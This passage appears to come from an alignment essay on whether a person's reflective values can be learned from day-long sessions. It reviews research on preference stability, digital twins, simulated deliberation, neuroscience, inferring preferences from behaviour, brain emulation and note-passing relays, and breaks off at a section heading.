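Sobel starts from the claims that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser who lived first as a parent and then without children would experience the childless life as a former parent, not as someone who had never had a child. Sobel considers erasing the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, along with many others, is very different from living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad.

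Rosati objects that an adviser who could fully appreciate lives that call for different sensibilities would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own left with which to prefer one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, uses the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, which is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop. Rosati also doubts that people would care what such an adviser wanted for them, since someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it.

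Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves such an adviser impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to theories on which the adviser knows everything about the person's options. They might not apply to a theory that asked what the person would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* finds a similar gap in Sobel's argument, which assumes that the adviser must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, the adviser can have incomplete information and still rank most lives correctly.

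Brandt and Railton wanted to define what is good for a person, so any case their definition gets wrong counts against it. But as crazy88 points out, extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what people value, and a method can be useful without being perfect. To repair it, crazy88 suggests imagining many versions of the person, each with a different history, who vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, so that no version has to live more than one life.

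The parliament still needs a rule for who gets a seat. If most of the lives open to a person would drive them mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. In a close case, the allocation of seats may decide the result. In a parliament of Pettigrews where those who adopted vote for adopting and those who didn't vote against it, the verdict would depend on how many members were on each side, and their experience would provide no basis for choosing those numbers.

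### Reflection with more than one end point

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem as an objection to the idea of letting an idealised self decide. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. It is unclear whether their idealised reflection should include reading it, because they would probably call the effect brainwashing beforehand but would call it insight afterwards.

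Carlsmith looks for a neutral way to decide such cases and doesn't find one. Full information seems the most promising, but someone who knew every fact would still have to settle conflicts between their intuitions and principles. Their current views about how to reflect may also conflict or be mistaken. Asking which process they would approve of after going through it is too weak a test, because successful brainwashing would pass. Edelman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attempts to clean up revealed preferences, because deciding what counts as "full information" already takes a judgement about what is good for people.

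Adding more reflection doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, someone can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody checked their work for another thousand. David Enoch raises another problem by comparing reflection to a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, they would have no such reason. Similarly, if reflection makes its own conclusions right, it is hard to explain why anyone should reflect carefully.

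Carlsmith doesn't rule out that all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to much the same place, and he expects at least partial agreement. For example, hardly any version of him would devote its life to eating as many bricks as possible. But the order in which people read books and meet each other clearly affects what they come to value, and more time might not undo this.

Sometimes more time doesn't help. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. If they wait to see how they feel, they will learn only that they regret whatever they did. Adoption could have the opposite effect, so that Pettigrew would be equally glad whether or not he adopted. Each later self would be sincere and well informed about its own life, and neither would show that the other was mistaken.

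The function f can be changed to fit these cases. Suppose the person's brain contains no value for 0110, and their answer depends on which of two books they read last. A four-second session would produce a 0 or a 1, which the questioner would record as a discovery, but a copy of the person who had read the other book last would give the opposite answer. When f and g belonged to two different people, any fixed answer was wrong for one of them. Here f and g are two possible futures of one person, and neither answer is wrong unless one book is a better guide than the other.

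The first premise is therefore only partly about missing facts. A day's conversation may not reveal whether Pettigrew could cope with years of broken sleep, or how likely he is to be glad that he adopted, but time might. Even time may not reveal how much weight he should give to his later self, since ten more years would probably change the weight he gives it without showing that the new weight was right.

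## How far quick answers differ from later judgments

To test the first premise directly, researchers would ask people what they value, let them reflect for as long as they need, and ask again. No study has done this, and researchers could not be sure they had observed anyone's final view, because there is no agreed sign that reflection is complete. They have made smaller comparisons, over periods from minutes to years, and usually find that some answers change. It is harder to tell whether the later answers are closer to what the person would finally think.

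### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The results cover 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

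When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were consistent too, choosing the same patient about 99 percent of the time. On the three pairs that divided the larger group, people went against their own usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time on every repeated pair.

People seem to have varied their answers because the choices were close, not because they rushed. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal under the weights they seemed to give to factors like years of life gained and time spent waiting. If someone picks one patient six times out of ten, a questioner learns that the person finds the two claims about equally strong. That is useful to know, and learning it takes only a few minutes of questions spread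 over several days.

Longer reflection might still settle the close calls. The participants heard no new arguments, and in the larger study they took a median of six seconds to answer a repeated pair. The consistent answers aren't necessarily final either, since a person can give the same answer ten times and then change it after hearing a good objection.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers, since even models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89 percent. Still, an AI trained on a person's answers from one session would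 make noticeably different choices from one trained on the same person's answers from another.

A single answer can also be unclear about what the person means. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. They describe the answers as "top of mind". Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent, but some of these people wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. A follow-up question could clear up most of this ambiguity in a minute, so the ambiguity is a weakness of one-shot surveys and gives little support to the idea that values are slow to learn.

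### What two hours of conversation reveals

In 2024, Park, Zou and colleagues tested how much a model could learn about a person from one interview in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the General Social Survey, a widely used opinion survey, as that person would. They then compared the model's answers with the person's own.

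The study's original headline figure was 85 percent, which was the model's accuracy divided by how often participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the new results, with the same kind of ratio for each row.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Answers matched | Share of the person's own consistency |
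|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer already scores 75 percent, so a ratio of 87 percent is less close to complete than it sounds. The interview closes a little under half of the gap between predicting from someone's demographic details and matching that person's own consistency.

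Most of that benefit comes from a small amount of conversation. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so a whole day of similar conversation would probably add little on these questions. The questions mostly concern facts and opinions that people already have, so the result is weak evidence about opinions they have yet to form.

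The interviews also did not make the simulations more accurate in economic games, in which people divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when there is something to gain.

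Researchers call a model of one person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on a much wider range of tasks. They built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited those people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share an article. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734.

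The twins did better at ranking people, such as predicting who would like an idea more than others. But the correlation between their answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation for demographic facts alone was 0.15.

Some later twins have done better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59. They tested the twins on other questions from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues used new tasks, which probably explains part of the difference. Peng and colleagues also found that their twins' answers were closer to a generic model's than to those of the people they represented. In the newer results from Park and colleagues, by contrast, the simulations with both interview and survey data matched the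 right person 73 percent of the time and a generic simulation 64 percent. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality questionnaires, found that many models still stayed near the population average, even when their average error was low.

The twin studies are weaker evidence about the first premise than they may appear. They score a twin by whether its answers match the person's, so a perfect twin would copy hasty answers along with considered ones. A low score doesn't show that the person's values are hard to learn, because the model may have used the information it was given poorly.

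### What guided reflection adds

A questioner can also help someone think, as well as record what they say. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried this by asking 21 people to explain what "respectful" behaviour meant in a simple computer world where characters pick apples. Each person judged a few examples and gave reasons. A language model then proposed a rule that might explain their judgments and suggested other things to consider. The person replied, could revise their judgments, and then explained their view of the case where the model's prediction was most uncertain.

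The conversations took 16 minutes on average. A model that read them predicted the person's judgments of new cases with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective step. In a second study, nine people discussed whom a driverless car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The conversations took 18 minutes, and accuracy was 65 percent with reflection and 53 percent without.

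These are sizeable gains for so little time, but questioning can create preferences as well as reveal them. Participants labelled the new cases straight after the conversation, and several had changed their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions. The model may have been predicting views that the conversation had just helped create. The study did not follow up with participants, for example a month later, to check whether those views lasted.

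Most participants did little revising. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went through the loop intended for people whose views had changed. In the driving study, a simple model trained on 30 of a person's choices reached 79 percent accuracy, well above the result from a reflective conversation about six examples. For that kind of dilemma, using more choices improved accuracy more than discussing a few at length.

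### Second thoughts after acting on advice

People may also change their minds because they find out how things went. To record this, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE, described in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026). It prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ends, and again when an email suggests they may have acted on the advice. For example, someone who discussed travel plans might get the second prompt when a booking confirmation arrives.

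Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Relevance ratings changed most often (54 times), followed by trust ratings (40 times, 32 of them downward). Clarity ratings changed less often but fell furthest on average, by three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

Eight people are far too few to establish how common such changes are. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant result (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five kinds of rating. About 69 percent of the captured conversations were about homework. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without acting on them, so some of the changes may be the same kind of wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found.

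The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed a video to understand it, and ended up with less food than expected. Both learned something about the advice, but what they wanted from it stayed the same. An AI with better information could have avoided both problems without knowing more about their values.

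BITE found one change in how a participant judged answers. The repeated questions made this person more aware of how readily chatbots give approval, and more sceptical of it. They might well have rated the same answer differently at the end of the fortnight, even if they had never acted on that answer.

### Treatment wishes over months of illness

The longest studies are of seriously ill people. Doctors often ask them in advance whether they would want treatments like resuscitation or a ventilator, partly because patients may later be unable to say. One good conversation would be enough if these wishes were stable.

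*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their wishes. Earlier reviews had found wishes to be mostly stable, but Murali and colleagues say those reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

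However, the new review counts a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, so studies that ask more often will find more instability even if nobody's underlying view changes. Suppose every patient has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time. Then 18 percent of patients will appear to have changed their minds if researchers ask twice, and 52 percent if they ask seven times, the most in any of the reviewed studies.

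The review's analysis fits this explanation fairly well. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions, while the total length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If people's values were changing slowly and steadily, the longer studies should have found more change. Fifteen studies are too few to settle the matter, and Murali and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

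Some of the changes have identifiable causes. Wishes shifted with patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A doctor can correct a misunderstanding in a conversation, so this kind of change doesn't require a long wait. In another study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. They may have learned something there that no conversation would have taught them, or just been reacting to a bad week.

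Broad priorities seem to change less over time than the balance between them. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* started with 82 frail older people and asked them over 24 weeks how important six aims were to them. For each of five aims, including being comfortable, staying independent and supporting the people close to them, at least 80 percent of those with enough answers to compare gave consistent ratings. For the sixth, extending life, only 61 percent did. Almost anyone can say they want to be comfortable, but the value of living longer depends on what the extra months would be like.

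Researchers know less about why this happens, or about values outside medicine. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that just over half of the preferences measured in 39 studies concerned treatments. They conclude that research has focused too much on specific therapies and too little on what matters most to people.

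Patients who state their wishes in advance are predicting how they will feel in a situation they haven't been in. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. One common error is projection bias, which Murali and colleagues describe as assuming that current preferences will persist despite changes in health, emotions and understanding. Another is impact bias, which is overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Either could lead a healthy person to refuse a treatment they would accept once ill.

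The end-of-life studies fit this idea but don't test it directly, because they compare what people want at different times, not what people predicted they would want. In a direct test, researchers would ask patients what they expect to want if their condition worsens, then ask those whose condition does worsen what they want now. The forecast could still be wrong even if the first interview lasted all day, for much the same reason Paul gives about parenthood.

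### What seems to fit into a day

The longest single conversation in these studies took about two hours, so any conclusion about a full day of interviewing is an extrapolation. Still, a day seems like ample time to learn a person's broad priorities, their opinions on familiar questions and their verdicts on clear moral cases. It should also be enough to find wishes that rest on a factual mistake, if the questioner knows the facts.

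Close calls pose a different problem. If a person's answers depend on their mood, eight hours of questions on one bad day may reveal less than eight one-hour sessions in different weeks. In capability amplification, the records used to train a model of H could come from many different days, which would average out much of this variation and help more than a longer session limit would.

A day seems least likely to be enough to learn how someone will weigh more time against a better quality of life once they are seriously ill, or how they will feel about any other major change they haven't yet lived through. The first premise is best supported for these judgments, although the evidence comes mostly from medical decisions. There is almost no evidence either way about moral views that develop through years of argument and reading, because the studies that lasted years were about medical treatment,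 and none of the studies of moral views lasted more than two weeks.

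## Whether the knowledge can come from somewhere other than the conversation

The second premise is that a person's values-upon-reflection can be learned only from that person, in a session. This was true of the random function f by stipulation. But real people leave written records, resemble one another and have brains that scientists can study. Christiano named neuroscience as a possible but slow source of this knowledge.

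### Starting from the written record

The premise is most natural if amplification starts from the empty policy, as in the original argument, because every later policy then reduces to calls to H. H includes tools, so the person in a session can look things up, but only as much as they can read in a day.

A project today would more likely start from a large language model, which has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Later policies would then reduce to calls to H and to this model. The model can't distinguish two people who would answer alike in every session, unless its training data includes something about one of them. But if it has learned how people with certain histories and temperaments tend to turn out, it can use a day's answers as evidence about views the person doesn't hold yet. The case of f had no such connection, because f's values on short strings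 are no evidence about its values on longer ones.

Some of the text also took years of reflection to produce, such as memoirs by parents of grown children and books by philosophers who abandoned their earlier views. The model gets the results without anyone having to repeat those years of reflection. So the second premise is false for the conclusions that people in general reach, at least those they have written down.

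Models still learn this general knowledge imperfectly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with two decades of the World Values Survey in 40 countries. The models placed most countries close to their latest surveyed position on a map of cultural values, though usually several years behind it. They captured only part of the change over time, added change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. National change differs from reflection because it also comes from younger people replacing older ones. But a model that expects a country's values to keep moving in one direction could make the same mistake about a person.

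Many people also have a written record in their own diaries, messages and years of email. This is closer to the kind of source the premise excludes, because it is about the person in question and the AI can read it outside any session. It would show how they changed their mind about marriage or religion, which is some evidence of how they will change it again, but it cannot include anything that has not happened yet.

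### Predicting how people change their minds

A deliberative poll provides a test of whether models can go further, because it aims to measure a small, collective version of values-upon-reflection. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

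One such poll, in 2017, asked South Koreans whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, 57.0 percent initially wanted to resume construction, compared with 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. A forecast that assumed nobody would change their mind would have been only about two points off. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), six language models each played 498 panellists, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Simulated support started at 29 to 89 percent across the models, and every model ended with a majority for stopping construction.

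When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction, but they didn't reproduce it when playing the panel's members. Discussion also had little effect on the simulated panellists' final positions. Those who never saw each other's arguments finished within nine points of those who did.

This test is harsh in some ways. Five facts are a thin description of a person, the simulated discussion was much shorter than the real one, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model given a long interview might do better.

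Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used an American poll of 526 registered voters, with 13 facts about each. The voters' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with three other models, and barely changed with a fifth. The voters had taken part in structured deliberation, whereas the models in this comparison only read a briefing. The models are at least about a year old.

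A control experiment suggests a more basic problem. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles on subjects like pasta and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested. Reading about pasta doesn't improve people's opinion of Republicans, so some of the movement must come from the change in the prompt. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports similar noise. Real people switched sides on 8.1 percent of questions over ten days, while several standard kinds of simulated person, all run on one model, switched on 15 to 18 percent. A better method reduced this to 7.4 percent, so developers can fix part of the noise.

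Models seem to be worse at predicting the effect of an intervention than at predicting opinions. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares three models with simple statistical formulas on experiments about climate change. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points, slightly more than the formulas' 23 to 24. Their predictions of how much an intervention changed the average answer were off by about nine points, compared with four for the formulas. The formulas had the advantage of being fitted to data from other participants in the same experiments.

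Even a correct prediction for a group may be little help in predicting one member's opinion. Average opinion in the Korean poll barely moved during the three-day session, but individuals may have moved a lot in opposite directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in three other deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions about individuals. The researchers interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and separately asked how new circumstances would affect their opinions. For example, someone worried about cameras might say how they would feel if the footage were kept for only two days. The best system predicted current opinions with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for always giving the most common answer and 85 percent for participants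 who answered again two weeks later. The corresponding figures for changes of opinion were 69, 58 and 86 percent. Measured from the most common answer to participants' own consistency, the best system closed about 60 percent of the gap for current opinions but under 40 percent for changes.

Longer transcripts improved the predictions of current opinions by about five points but made almost no difference to the predictions of change. GPT-4o usually got the direction right when an opinion changed, but was poor at predicting whether it would change. Accuracy fell from 63 to 39 percent when GPT-4o received another participant's transcript, so the transcripts did contain personal information. But participants were saying on the spot how a hypothetical would affect them, so the benchmark measures what they expect to think, which may differ from what they would actually think.

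*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared how models revised political opinions with how people actually revised theirs. The 341 people had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to change their own. Twelve open models were given these people's demographic details and personality scores, but their revisions correlated only weakly with the people's. The models also changed their ratings more than the people did, and most moved further towards the ratings they saw.

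The test covering the longest period uses *Americans' Changing Lives*, a survey that followed the same people from 1986 to 2019. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict a person's answers in 2019 from that person's earlier ones. Accuracy improved with model size, but more slowly than it did for opinion surveys. The largest model compared had 70 billion parameters, so current frontier models may be better at all these tasks. The available results support using models, with some care, to estimate what people in general conclude, but give little reason yet to trust them on what a particular person would conclude after years of thought.

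### Reading values from the brain

Brain activity can provide evidence of what people value without their having to put it into words. When people consider a snack, a gamble or a sum of money, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum tends to rise with how much they value it. In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned people who were only looking at consumer goods and had not yet been asked to choose between them. Activity in these regions predicted which goods the same people later chose outside the scanner.

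In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people while they shopped and correctly predicted about 60 percent of their decisions to buy or not from brain activity, which is better than chance but not impressive. What the shoppers said they liked was a much better guide, and adding the scans improved on it only slightly. Scanning people who are willing to answer questions is therefore very expensive and adds little information.

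A signal of this kind also reflects what the person wants now. In 2009, Todd Hare and colleagues scanned dieters as they decided whether to eat various foods. The value signal reflected both a food's taste and its healthiness in those who exercised self-control, but only its taste in those who didn't. All of them were trying to lose weight, so anyone who took the signal as a record of their values would have wrongly concluded that some didn't care about their health.

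Experiments on animals separate wanting from other kinds of value more sharply. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that raising dopamine in rats makes them work harder for sugar, but they don't seem to enjoy it more. If people can also want something more without enjoying it more, as addiction suggests, a strong signal before someone takes a drug is no evidence that they would approve of taking it after thinking about it.

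Scientists can also decode some of what people are thinking. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that people heard or silently imagined, after scanning each person's brain for about 16 hours. A better decoder might reveal doubts that someone is reluctant to mention, but it couldn't reveal a conclusion the person hasn't reached. To predict that conclusion, researchers would need to know how the brain's evaluations change with argument and experience, and they would have to follow people during those changes to find out.

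New studies of people take calendar time, which amplification can't reduce by much. A team of a million copies might design a better study in an afternoon and analyse the results in another. If the study follows new parents for five years, though, the team has to wait five years for the results. It can learn more from existing data, such as the 33 years of *Americans' Changing Lives*, and can choose experiments that give answers sooner, but it can't find out this week how today's childless adults will feel about parenthood in 2031.

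The second premise is that there is no other source, so the delay doesn't support it. An AI could start without the results and receive them when they are ready. How much harm it might do in the meantime bears on the fourth premise.

### Why more data on behaviour does not settle what someone wants

Solving the prediction problem would still leave what Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks the problem is wide open.

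People make mistakes, and a perfect model of someone's behaviour reproduces them. An AI meant to do better than that person therefore needs a way to tell which parts of the behaviour to discard. Greater predictive accuracy doesn't help, because two models can predict the behaviour equally well even when an action counts as a mistake in one and a preference in the other.

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved a mathematical version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. An explanation fits if applying p to R gives exactly the behaviour in the table.

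Consider someone who vows every morning to give up coffee and drinks a cup every afternoon. At least four explanations fit.

| What the person wants | How they turn wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To give up coffee | Sensibly, except that they give in to temptation |
| The exact opposite | By the same process with every want reversed |
| To make the vow each morning and drink the coffee each afternoon | Perfectly rationally |
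| Nothing at all | By following this routine whatever they want |

Further observation can't distinguish between these explanations because they predict the same behavior in every case, including future ones. But they imply completely different ways to help. An AI that accepted the first would hide the coffee, while one that accepted the third would have a fresh pot ready at four.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this doesn't help:

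1. Any explanation that fits can generate the person's whole behaviour in one short extra step, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few lines of code can turn the behaviour into the third explanation, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A few more produce the fourth. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
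3. A few lines can also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. The second explanation is therefore about as simple as the first.
4. The first explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. This seems to take information that isn't in the behaviour, so the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the third and fourth.

The first three steps are proofs that assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size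 of every such effect.

Choosing wrongly could lead to a large loss. Without any assumptions about the planner, whatever an AI does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The table leaves out evidence from brain scans. The four explanations describe different internal processes, so a scan might rule out the fourth by showing that the person does weigh the options. It is less clear that a scan could rule out the second. Neuroscientists call activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex a value signal because it rises for things that people choose and say they like. Someone who doubted that people choose what they want could call the same activity a signal of disvalue.

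The result helps the second premise because it implies that records of behaviour are not enough, however many there are. But it also counts against longer sessions. What a person says and does in a year-long interview is still behaviour, and all four explanations would fit it, so raising N doesn't solve the problem if the difficulty is how to interpret the evidence.

The complete table also includes information that observers usually lack, such as what the person would say about coffee, or about adopting a child, after ten years of reading, argument and experience. If values-upon-reflection are defined as the conclusion of some particular process, the observer can look them up in the table. But the observer still needs to know two things that are not facts about behaviour: which process is the right one, and whether to take the person's final statement at face value.

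### Supplying the missing assumptions in a day

People often interpret someone's behaviour the same way. Almost anyone would say the coffee drinker wants to quit and is struggling. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation and simplicity alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest building a few into an AI so that it can infer the rest from data.

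Someone can state the most basic facts about human values in a minute, such as that people usually try to get what they want, that a calm decision is generally a better guide than a craving, and that a person who drinks bleach by accident has made a mistake. These are enough to reject the last three explanations of the coffee drinker. A language model's training data also contains an enormous number of such judgements, in novels, advice columns and court reports, so the model may not need a session to learn them.

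The detailed assumptions are harder to get. In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about whether following the rule was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that an observer therefore can't just ask people how rational they are and take the answer as final.

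A day of questions could therefore reveal someone's current standards for what counts as a mistake, but these may change with reflection too. A person might now see their distrust of strangers as common sense and later decide it was prejudice. An AI that had learned the earlier standard would keep treating the distrust as a preference to satisfy.

In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano suggests inferring which ways of reasoning people prefer, and using these preferences to work out what people would decide if they thought for much longer or better. Someone can probably explain within a day that they trust decisions made after sleep more than decisions made in anger, and that they want to hear from people who disagree with them. If those preferences are stable, they could guide a process of reflection too long for any session. They won't always be enough, because people may have no settled view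 about whether a given influence is a good argument or a kind of brainwashing.

### Emulating a person who has years to think

Whole brain emulation would copy the structure of someone's brain in enough detail that a computer could run the copy and produce the same thoughts and behaviour. If the computer ran it a thousand times faster than a biological brain, the emulated person could think for ten years in less than four days. A one-day session would give them about two years and nine months to think.

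This would weaken the first premise more than the second. The knowledge would still come from the person, or from a copy of them, but the limit on each session would no longer matter much. A project could give the copy a library, people to argue with and as much time as it wanted.

Some kinds of slow knowledge would still be hard to get. A copy that wanted to know how it would feel about parenthood would need a child to raise, and a simulated child might be either too crude to teach it anything or so detailed that it would be a real child. The copy might be conscious too, and running it for decades to answer a question could then be a serious wrong. Isolation could change the copy in ways that the original person would reject. Copies given different books might still disagree at the end, and running them on a faster computer wouldn't settle which to believe.

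The technology is a long way off. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on that map correctly predicted which neurons help control feeding. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain is over a million times larger than that sample and has about 86 billion neurons.

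An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. The map shows which neurons connect at one moment, in dead tissue, but gives much less information about how strongly they affect each other or how the connections change with learning. A rough copy that couldn't learn might still answer familiar questions as the person would, but it would be useless for ten years of reflection because its views wouldn't change.

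AI may speed up this research considerably, but researchers would still have to scan the tissue and test the simulations against living brains. Projects that amplify language models could run long before that work is finished, and would have to rely on people who are available for only a day.

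## Whether many short-lived helpers can reproduce one long reflection

Suppose a project can consult someone for as many days as it likes, but each morning it gets a fresh copy who remembers none of the earlier days. According to the third premise, no combination of these days can reveal anything that a single day can't. The obvious workaround is a relay, in which each copy leaves notes for the next. Whether a relay can replace a year of unbroken reflection depends on how much of what the person would learn in that year can be passed on in notes.

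### What the note has to do

A relay can replace a long session if, at every handover, a fresh copy can read a note in part of a session and then respond to whatever comes next as the person would have after living through the whole history. This includes writing the next note as the long-lived person would have written it that evening.

The note has to stay short. If a session lasts eight hours and writing takes one, seven hours remain for reading and new thought. If the note took six minutes longer to read each day, reading it would fill all seven hours after 70 days, and the relay would stop making progress.

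Some histories can be summarized in a very short note. For example, suppose Christiano's random function is replaced with a rule that gives 1 if a string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, and each copy hears at most three bits. For the string 0110, the first copy hears 011 and answers 0. The second hears that answer and the last bit, 0, and correctly answers 0. Each answer serves as the next copy's note, so 500 copies can handle a string of a thousand bits.

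Larger running totals work the same way. Someone who scores a thousand considerations from −10 to 10 and adds up the scores will reach one of 20,001 possible totals. Fifteen bits are enough to record the total.

The random function, by contrast, gives unrelated answers to similar strings, so the note has to be as long as the history.

If only one question remains, a one-word note like "adopt" is always short enough, but some copy must be able to reach that verdict. If reaching it requires considering the whole history at once, no short-lived copy can do it. The condition therefore has to hold at every handover, not just the last.

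In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must replace a long record with a summary before they know the next question. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that someone with the record would need to send to someone with the question. Computer scientists have already calculated this length for many kinds of question.

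No reader, however intelligent, can manage with a shorter summary. In one of their examples, an agent has listed the outside packages that a software project uses, and someone may later ask whether any of them appears on an arbitrary list of unsafe packages. For a reader to answer every such question correctly, the summary must be about as long as the original list. In other cases a short summary may exist in theory, but there may be no practical way to write it.

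### Running totals and reopened questions

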